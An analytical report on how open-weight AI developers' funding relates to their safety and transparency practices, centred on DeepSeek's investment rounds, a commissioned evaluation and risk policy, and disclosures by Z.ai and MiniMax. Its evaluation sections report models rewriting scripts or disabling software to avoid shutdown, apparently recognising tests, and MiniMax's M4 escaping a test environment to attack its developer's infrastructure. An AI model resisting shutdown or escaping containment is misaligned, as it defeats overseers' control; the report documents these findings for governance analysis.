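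The two indices may also describe a company at different times. Wan and colleagues scored Meta on Llama 4, an open-weight model from 2025. The safety reviewers looked at evidence up to June 2026, by which time Meta had updated its safety framework and was turning towards closed models. Meta's D+ is therefore a doubtful measure of how it treated open releases. Mistral's transparency score is also a doubtful measure of its open releases, because Wan and colleagues scored it on Medium 3, whose weights Mistral had not released.

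### Sorting developers by funding model

The table summarizes the results for ten open-weight developers. Its last column uses the review by Casper and colleagues because RAND's main finding applies to its 37 families as a group.

| Developer | Main source of money | Transparency score | Safety grade | Safeguards in 2025 documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Software and consulting for businesses | 95 | Not graded | Data curation |
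| AI21 Labs | Business customers | 66 | Not graded | Not reviewed |
| Mistral | Business customers and investors | 18 (closed model) | F | Not reviewed |
| DeepSeek | Hosted access | 32 | F | None |
| Z.ai | Hosted access and investors | Did not respond | D− | None |
| Meta | Advertising | 31 | D+ | Not reviewed |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | 26 | D− | Data curation |
| Google | Advertising and cloud computing | 41 (closed model) | C | Data curation |
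| NVIDIA | Chips | Declined | Not graded | Data curation |
| OpenAI | Closed models | 35 (closed model) | C | Data curation, tampering test |

The two indexes omit half of the funding models. Neither includes Moonshot AI or MiniMax, which earn money from licences, or any project funded by crypto tokens. Wan and colleagues left out non-profit and academic developers because their practices differ from those of companies. Apertus and OLMo would probably have scored well on the questions about data, since their developers publish it.

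Developers with similar funding also differ greatly in transparency. Scores for the three that sell to businesses range from 18 to 95. They average 60, compared with about 29 for Meta and Alibaba, so the gap between the two groups is less than half the 77-point range within the first. Differences in customers' concerns and in competition probably explain more of the difference between IBM and Mistral than their funding does.

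The three Chinese companies are slightly easier to compare because they work under the same national laws. Z.ai depends on hosted access for revenue and Alibaba on its other businesses, yet their safety scores are almost identical. DeepSeek's funding resembles Z.ai's, but it scored 0.41 lower. The Future of Life Institute tells all three that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. Regulation can explain their similarities, but neither regulation nor funding explains why DeepSeek scored lower.

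### How many developers a proper test would need

A common rule of thumb gives the number of developers needed in each of two groups to detect a real difference reliably:

n ≈ 16·(s/d)²

Scores in the transparency index have a standard deviation of about 24 points. To detect a difference of 15 points, the gap between open and closed developers, a researcher would need about 41 developers in each group. RAND's 37 model families would be too few to compare even two funding models, and several families can come from the same developer.

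A larger sample would not remove the other differences between developers, of which capability is probably the most important. The companies with the three best safety grades build some of the strongest models, which need more dangerous-capability tests, and they have more staff to run them. In the transparency index, developers of less capable models have the advantage. Writer said its model cost about $7 million to $8 million, and IBM's cost $10 million, whereas a leading model costs hundreds of millions. IBM and Writer may be transparent because they sell to businesses, or because cheap models leave them fewer secrets to protect, and two companies are too few to tell which.

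Open-weight developers also differ in the strength of their models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A fair comparison of the two developers' testing would have to account for that difference.

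The open and closed categories go out of date quickly. The transparency index counts Amazon as closed because its 2025 flagship model was closed. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Mistral all now have open-weight models, and moving the four into the open group cuts the open group's lead from 15 points to six.

Money alone does not explain disclosure well. AI21 Labs, a start-up, scored more than twice as high as Meta or Alibaba, although both could afford far more documentation. Companies' rankings also change when their main source of income does not. Among the six companies in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, while advertising funded its models throughout. The researchers replaced many of the questions between those editions, but each year they asked every company the same ones.

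### Evaluations

Companies test a model's capabilities, which help sell it, much more often than its risks. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch.

Of the five companies with open-weight flagships, the two that did so both sell mainly to businesses. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which rely on other income, did not. A split like this would occur by chance one time in ten, so it modestly supports the argument that business customers pay for some risk testing.

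The support does not extend to worst-case fine-tuning evaluations. IBM has a near-perfect transparency score, but its documentation mentions no test of a tampered model. OpenAI published the only such test in the review by Casper and colleagues. One example can't show that revenue from closed models leads to these tests, especially since Google also had such revenue and reported no such test for Gemma 3.

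### Staged release

None of the ten developers in the review by Casper and colleagues reported a staged release, so these comparisons cannot show whether funding affects the practice. OpenAI's delay with gpt-oss does not count as a staged release, because the public had no access to the model in the meantime.

Seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed the stages of a release. Google, for example, said it tests Gemini internally, then gives trusted outsiders access, and then offers it to a small share of users. Google can withdraw Gemini at any stage. Companies receive credit in the index for describing their release process, however short the stages are.

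A more useful comparison would record what each developer had decided in advance would stop a release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards that set clear thresholds for publishing weights. Seven companies in the transparency index disclosed risk thresholds of some kind, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral were among those that did not. These three are funded in different ways but are all based outside the United States, so the result again fits differences in country at least as well as differences in funding.

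The staged releases by Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Mistral later in 2026 would give researchers some variation to study. Counting the days of delay would not be enough, because all three companies sold hosted access during the wait.

### Model cards

Documentation is the safety practice most clearly linked to funding. Stanford CRFM reports that business-focused companies scored about five times as high as the others on questions about the data, computing and other resources behind a model. This is consistent with business customers' lawyers and regulators asking for data records.

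Large developers as a group document much more than the average person who shares a model. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (2024) examined Hugging Face and found that about 15.9% of usable, service-ready models had documentation on evaluation and 2.2% had documentation on risk. Many of the models without such documentation presumably come from individuals and small teams with no revenue, so the low figures are of little use for comparing commercial funding models.

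Even the large companies with business customers have not provided complete documentation. AI21 Labs came third for transparency but earned no points for disclosing the size, languages or subjects of its training data. Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

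## What happened when developers' funding changed

IBM and DeepSeek differ in country, size, customers and leadership as well as funding, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of funding. Following one developer over time removes some of these differences. DeepSeek had the same founder and home country before and after it took outside investment in June 2026, so neither can explain any change in its safety practices after the investment.

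But other things change over time too. Models get stronger, new laws take effect and rivals adopt new habits. Meta's fall in the transparency rankings, for example, happened without a change in its main source of income. A researcher can partly correct for such trends by subtracting what happened at similar developers whose funding stayed the same:

effect of new funding ≈ change at the newly funded developer − average change at the others

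In a hypothetical example, a developer adopts three new safety practices in the year after it takes investors' money, while similar developers with no new money adopt two. If all of them would otherwise have adopted practices at the same rate, the funding would explain about one of the three. But with only one newly funded developer, a single manager's decision could also explain the extra practice.

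### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

*DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that until 2026 all of DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund also started by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. DIGITIMES relays a September 2025 report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of severe risks. DeepSeek did not publish the results, and the scope of the evaluation is unknown. The Future of Life Institute later gave DeepSeek an F, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, about two weeks before news of the company's first outside funding round.

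DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in that round. Liang contributed 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元* (杨, 2026). The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) reports that investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They received financial information and priority in later rounds, but no voting rights, and they can't sell their shares for five years.

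The one exception was China's national AI investment fund, which invested 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek and received voting rights. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, values the company at about 400 billion yuan after the round, so the fund's money would have bought roughly 0.25% of it.

The second round, in October, was about twice as large. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Company records list Tencent, funds backed by CATL, the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom, and an entity under Citic Securities, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. They invested through a partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile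 contributed about 7.7% of the partnership's money, giving it an indirect stake of about 1.3% in DeepSeek.

| Date | Funding | Safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | High-Flyer only | Press report of an unpublished risk evaluation |
| June 2026 | First outside round, over 50 billion yuan | None known |
| October 2026 | Second round, reportedly about 105.5 billion yuan | None known |
| 25 November 2026 | No change | Concordia AI publishes an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned |
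| 3 December 2026 | No change | DeepSeek publishes a systemic risk policy |

DeepSeek also raised its API prices sharply in August, so its revenue may have changed in the same months as its investors.

### The evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned

Concordia AI, which also worked on the open-weight framework with Z.ai, tested the August version of DeepSeek's flagship model, V4 Pro. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These terms gave DeepSeek little control over the report, but Concordia also offers consulting and may want more work from AI companies.

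The tests covered hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia ran them with and without extra guardrails, and compared V4 Pro with its own April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia also checked whether V4 Pro's training data included the test questions and whether the model appeared to detect that it was being tested.

V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. Hacking and biology caused the most concern. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, for example, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

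The August version was much safer than the April one, but its safety depended heavily on guardrails. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points. In shutdown tests, V4 Pro rewrote a script to avoid being shut down 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Concordia AI urges caution about this result because the model often appeared to recognise the test.

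Other testers found similar weaknesses. Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) reports that the US research group FAR.AI called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle. In October, the Beijing group Fangcun AI tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, which disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 2% when testers told the model to allow the shutdown. Fangcun also found that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models on several safety tests.

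DeepSeek paid for the kind of outside evaluation that most open-weight developers have not published, and the results were unflattering. They came out more than three months after the model, too late to influence its release. Concordia tested V4 Pro through an API, so the results also don't measure what someone could do by retraining the downloaded weights.

### The systemic risk policy

A week later, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on severe risks. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the policy in detail. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for a given form of release make the risk acceptable.

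DeepSeek approves hosted access and open weights separately, so a model that is safe enough for its API may not be safe enough to publish. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that every model DeepSeek plans to open must be tested without service guardrails.

The evaluators then place the model at one of three levels in each risk area. They compare it with the strongest open-weight model and a reference set of frontier models.

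| Level | Compared with other models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model, but is below the frontier | Analyse how close the model is to a red line, add safeguards, test without guardrails, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
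| L3 | Matches or exceeds the frontier | Document a safety margin below the red line and get the committee's approval |

A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If a model crosses one, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that DeepSeek keeps its evaluators organisationally separate from the teams that manage releases. This should protect evaluators from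 some pressure to meet a launch date, but the people who make the final decision still work for DeepSeek.

DeepSeek also promises a model card with every release. Each card will describe the training data, known limits and risk areas tested, summarise internal and outside results, and explain the decision to release. That explanation could be the most useful part, since Moonshot AI published none for Kimi K3. Outsiders can easily check whether DeepSeek keeps this promise.

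DeepSeek commits to more in its policy than Z.ai does in its framework, because DeepSeek applies the thresholds to its own models. But the policy would probably not have stopped V4 Pro. Concordia found the model weaker than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, which suggests the model would be at L1 in all of them.

A model's level can also change when competitors release new models. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 52 on a hacking test and the strongest open-weight model scores 50. DeepSeek's model is at L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes a model that scores 55, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned that risk can build up in this way. DeepSeek plans to record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could help, but the condition for L1 still depends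 on how the model compares with others.

A test without guardrails is also easier to pass than a worst-case fine-tuning evaluation, because the test leaves the model's refusal training in place. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to set the limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. 刘 doubts whether companies will enforce rules like these when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

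### Whether the new investors caused the change

The order of events fits the view that investors influenced what DeepSeek published about risk. DeepSeek had published little about severe risks while High-Flyer was its only funder, but it published an outside evaluation and a risk policy within six months of taking outside investment. According to DIGITIMES, Sarah Sun, who runs an AI governance non-profit in Singapore, told reporters that US developers publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising. DeepSeek may have begun publishing on risk for the same reason.

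Investors can influence a company even if they have no votes. DeepSeek went back to investors for more money within about four months, and it may want to raise more or list its shares. It also has more to lose, since a scandal that cut its latest reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan by a tenth would erase about 62 billion yuan. First-round investors have a reason to worry about such a scandal because the five-year ban on sales prevents them from selling beforehand.

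However, these investors had unusually little bargaining power. DeepSeek initially wanted 50 billion yuan in the second round and roughly doubled its target because demand was so strong, according to reports cited by Yicai Global. In the first round, its managers investigated the investment funds' backers to keep out unwanted investors. DeepSeek could easily have replaced an investor that demanded a safety policy.

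Liang also seems to have kept control of DeepSeek. Yicai reported in November that he still had it after the second round. According to a source Jiang quotes, Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. That doesn't sound like a promise to investors who had asked for safety, although the meeting took place six months before the evaluation.

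DeepSeek's greater wealth doesn't explain much either. If the 2025 report is correct, it had already completed a risk evaluation with High-Flyer's money. Concordia's fee is private, but a company that could afford to train V4 Pro could probably have afforded it. DeepSeek clearly published more. Its total safety investment may have grown too, but no published spending data show this.

Investors might also like the policy for commercial reasons. If DeepSeek keeps an L3 model's weights private, customers can use the model only through DeepSeek's own service, so the company does not have to compete with other hosts. ChinaTechNews notes that overseas users could lose access to the weights of DeepSeek's best models. Yicai Global reports that attention has turned to whether the company can deliver commercial results for its investors. Limiting open release of only its strongest models would help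 with that, whether or not that was the policy's purpose. DeepSeek insists it remains committed to open weights.

The lack of votes is therefore good evidence that investors did not order the change, but weaker evidence that they had no influence. Fundraising probably gave DeepSeek more reason to publish safety work. A contract that made investment conditional on the policy would be much stronger evidence of their influence, but none has become public.

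### Other explanations for DeepSeek's policy

EU law explains the policy's wording better than investor pressure does. Enforcement of the AI Act began in August, and the policy uses the act's term "systemic risk". The EU's code of practice names four systemic risks that providers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's policy lists almost the same risks. An investor worried about a scandal would have had no particular reason to choose those categories.

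DeepSeek could have copied the EU's categories because they were convenient, not because it feared a fine. Some of the similarity may also have come from a risk framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which DeepSeek drew on. Concordia also has links to the EU, whose AI Office selected it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

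Chinese officials could have encouraged the change too. DIGITIMES reports that Chinese companies kept their risk findings private because officials were vigilant about AI threats. If so, DeepSeek's decision to publish may mean it expected officials to react differently in 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing relaxes its rules when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. The timing fits this cycle, although Carnegie's examples of control are mainly ideological and DeepSeek's policy is not.

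The Chinese state is now an investor as well as a government, so the influence of investors is hard to separate from that of officials. The national AI fund's small share gives it few votes, but a company in Hangzhou would probably take its views seriously even if it had no votes. If a state-backed investor did ask for a safety policy, it might have been acting for the government rather than protecting its investment.

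Foreign customers are a weaker explanation. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked DeepSeek's app on government devices. They were worried about how the app handled data, and a policy on biological weapons would not reassure them. Companies that run the model on their own servers have more use for the new evaluation, because they need to know how the model behaves without DeepSeek's filters. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) presents the results as a question for those companies.

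DeepSeek's own explanation is that models have become much more capable. It wrote in the policy that research increasingly shows frontier models may pose systemic risks (每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策*, 2026). CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and found it was the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, though about eight months behind the leading US models (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI also found that the model did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had left out of its own report. V4 Pro was not especially dangerous for its time, so DeepSeek was probably preparing for later models.

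Other Chinese developers made similar changes at about the same time, which is the strongest reason to doubt that investors caused the change. Stan reports that Tencent worked with two outside safety firms to test its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Tencent pays for AI with profits from a large established business and did not need new investors. Alibaba and Moonshot AI have also reportedly announced new restrictions to prevent misuse, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

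If these companies are a fair comparison group, DeepSeek's new funding can explain only a small part of its change, because the others changed nearly as much. Tencent is an imperfect comparison because it also invested in DeepSeek, so the two could have influenced each other. Rising capability and government expectations affected all of these companies and together explain the timing better than DeepSeek's investors do. EU law probably shaped the policy's content.

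### Z.ai and MiniMax after their listings

Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Listed companies must publish accounts and tell shareholders about risks to their investment. Those risks can include fines or a damaged reputation after an accident, but not harm to other people that costs the company nothing.

The accounts reveal little about safety budgets. Safety work could have made up 1% (about 21 million yuan) or 10% (213 million yuan) of Z.ai's 2.13 billion yuan of research and development spending in the first half of 2026 without changing the reported total. But the listing gave Z.ai a formal occasion to tell investors that it assesses models before publishing their weights, and shareholders can ask about that later.

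Z.ai's safety documentation did not improve much immediately after the listing. GLM-4.6, released before the listing, had no tamper-resistant safeguards. The documentation for GLM-5, released a month after the listing, still contained little about safety, as did the documentation for GLM-5.2.

The larger change came in August, when Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, citing the model's hacking ability, and published several hacking scores. If the listing had been the main cause, some improvement should have appeared with GLM-5 or GLM-5.2. The listing could have had a delayed effect, since a company may need months to hire safety staff, but the model's new hacking ability explains the timing more simply.

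Shareholders did not visibly punish Z.ai for its thin safety documents. Jiang reports that the market valued Z.ai at $95 billion in June, compared with $17.7 billion for MiniMax. Shareholders rewarded new models and customers, as Z.ai's share price jumped after GLM-5 and MiniMax's jumped after the HUMAIN launch. Neither company has yet had to explain a serious accident to the market, so these gains don't show how shareholders would react to one.

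### What MiniMax withheld from M4

In early December 2026, MiniMax launched M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. According to Ma, the company said it had restricted some capabilities in the public version and would offer them separately to a limited number of "compliant domestic research institutions".

MiniMax disclosed that, during its own tests and training, M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes with no publicly known breaks. It said the model also found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code, and combined software flaws to escape a test environment, take control of the host machine and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal security as a result.

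Few open-weight developers have disclosed anything this serious about their own models. The disclosure could worry customers and regulators, and it shows that MiniMax examined what M4 could do as well as its scores. It is also good publicity, because a company that says it is withholding a capability is also telling everyone that its model has that capability.

How much the restriction protects people depends on how MiniMax applied it. Removing the capabilities through training could leave some protection in downloaded weights, but filters on MiniMax's servers would not. Ma's article groups MiniMax with companies that are delaying the release of their weights, but MiniMax's reported statement gives no release date and no test the weights must pass first.

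MiniMax's choice of who gets full access suggests that shareholders were not the main influence. The company earns most of its revenue abroad, and foreign security companies would probably pay for a model that can find unknown flaws. It gives up those sales, at least for now, by limiting the full version to Chinese research institutions. A company that cared only about its share price would have had reason to include foreign customers whose identity and security it had checked. MiniMax may have feared misuse abroad, expected objections from Beijing, or both.
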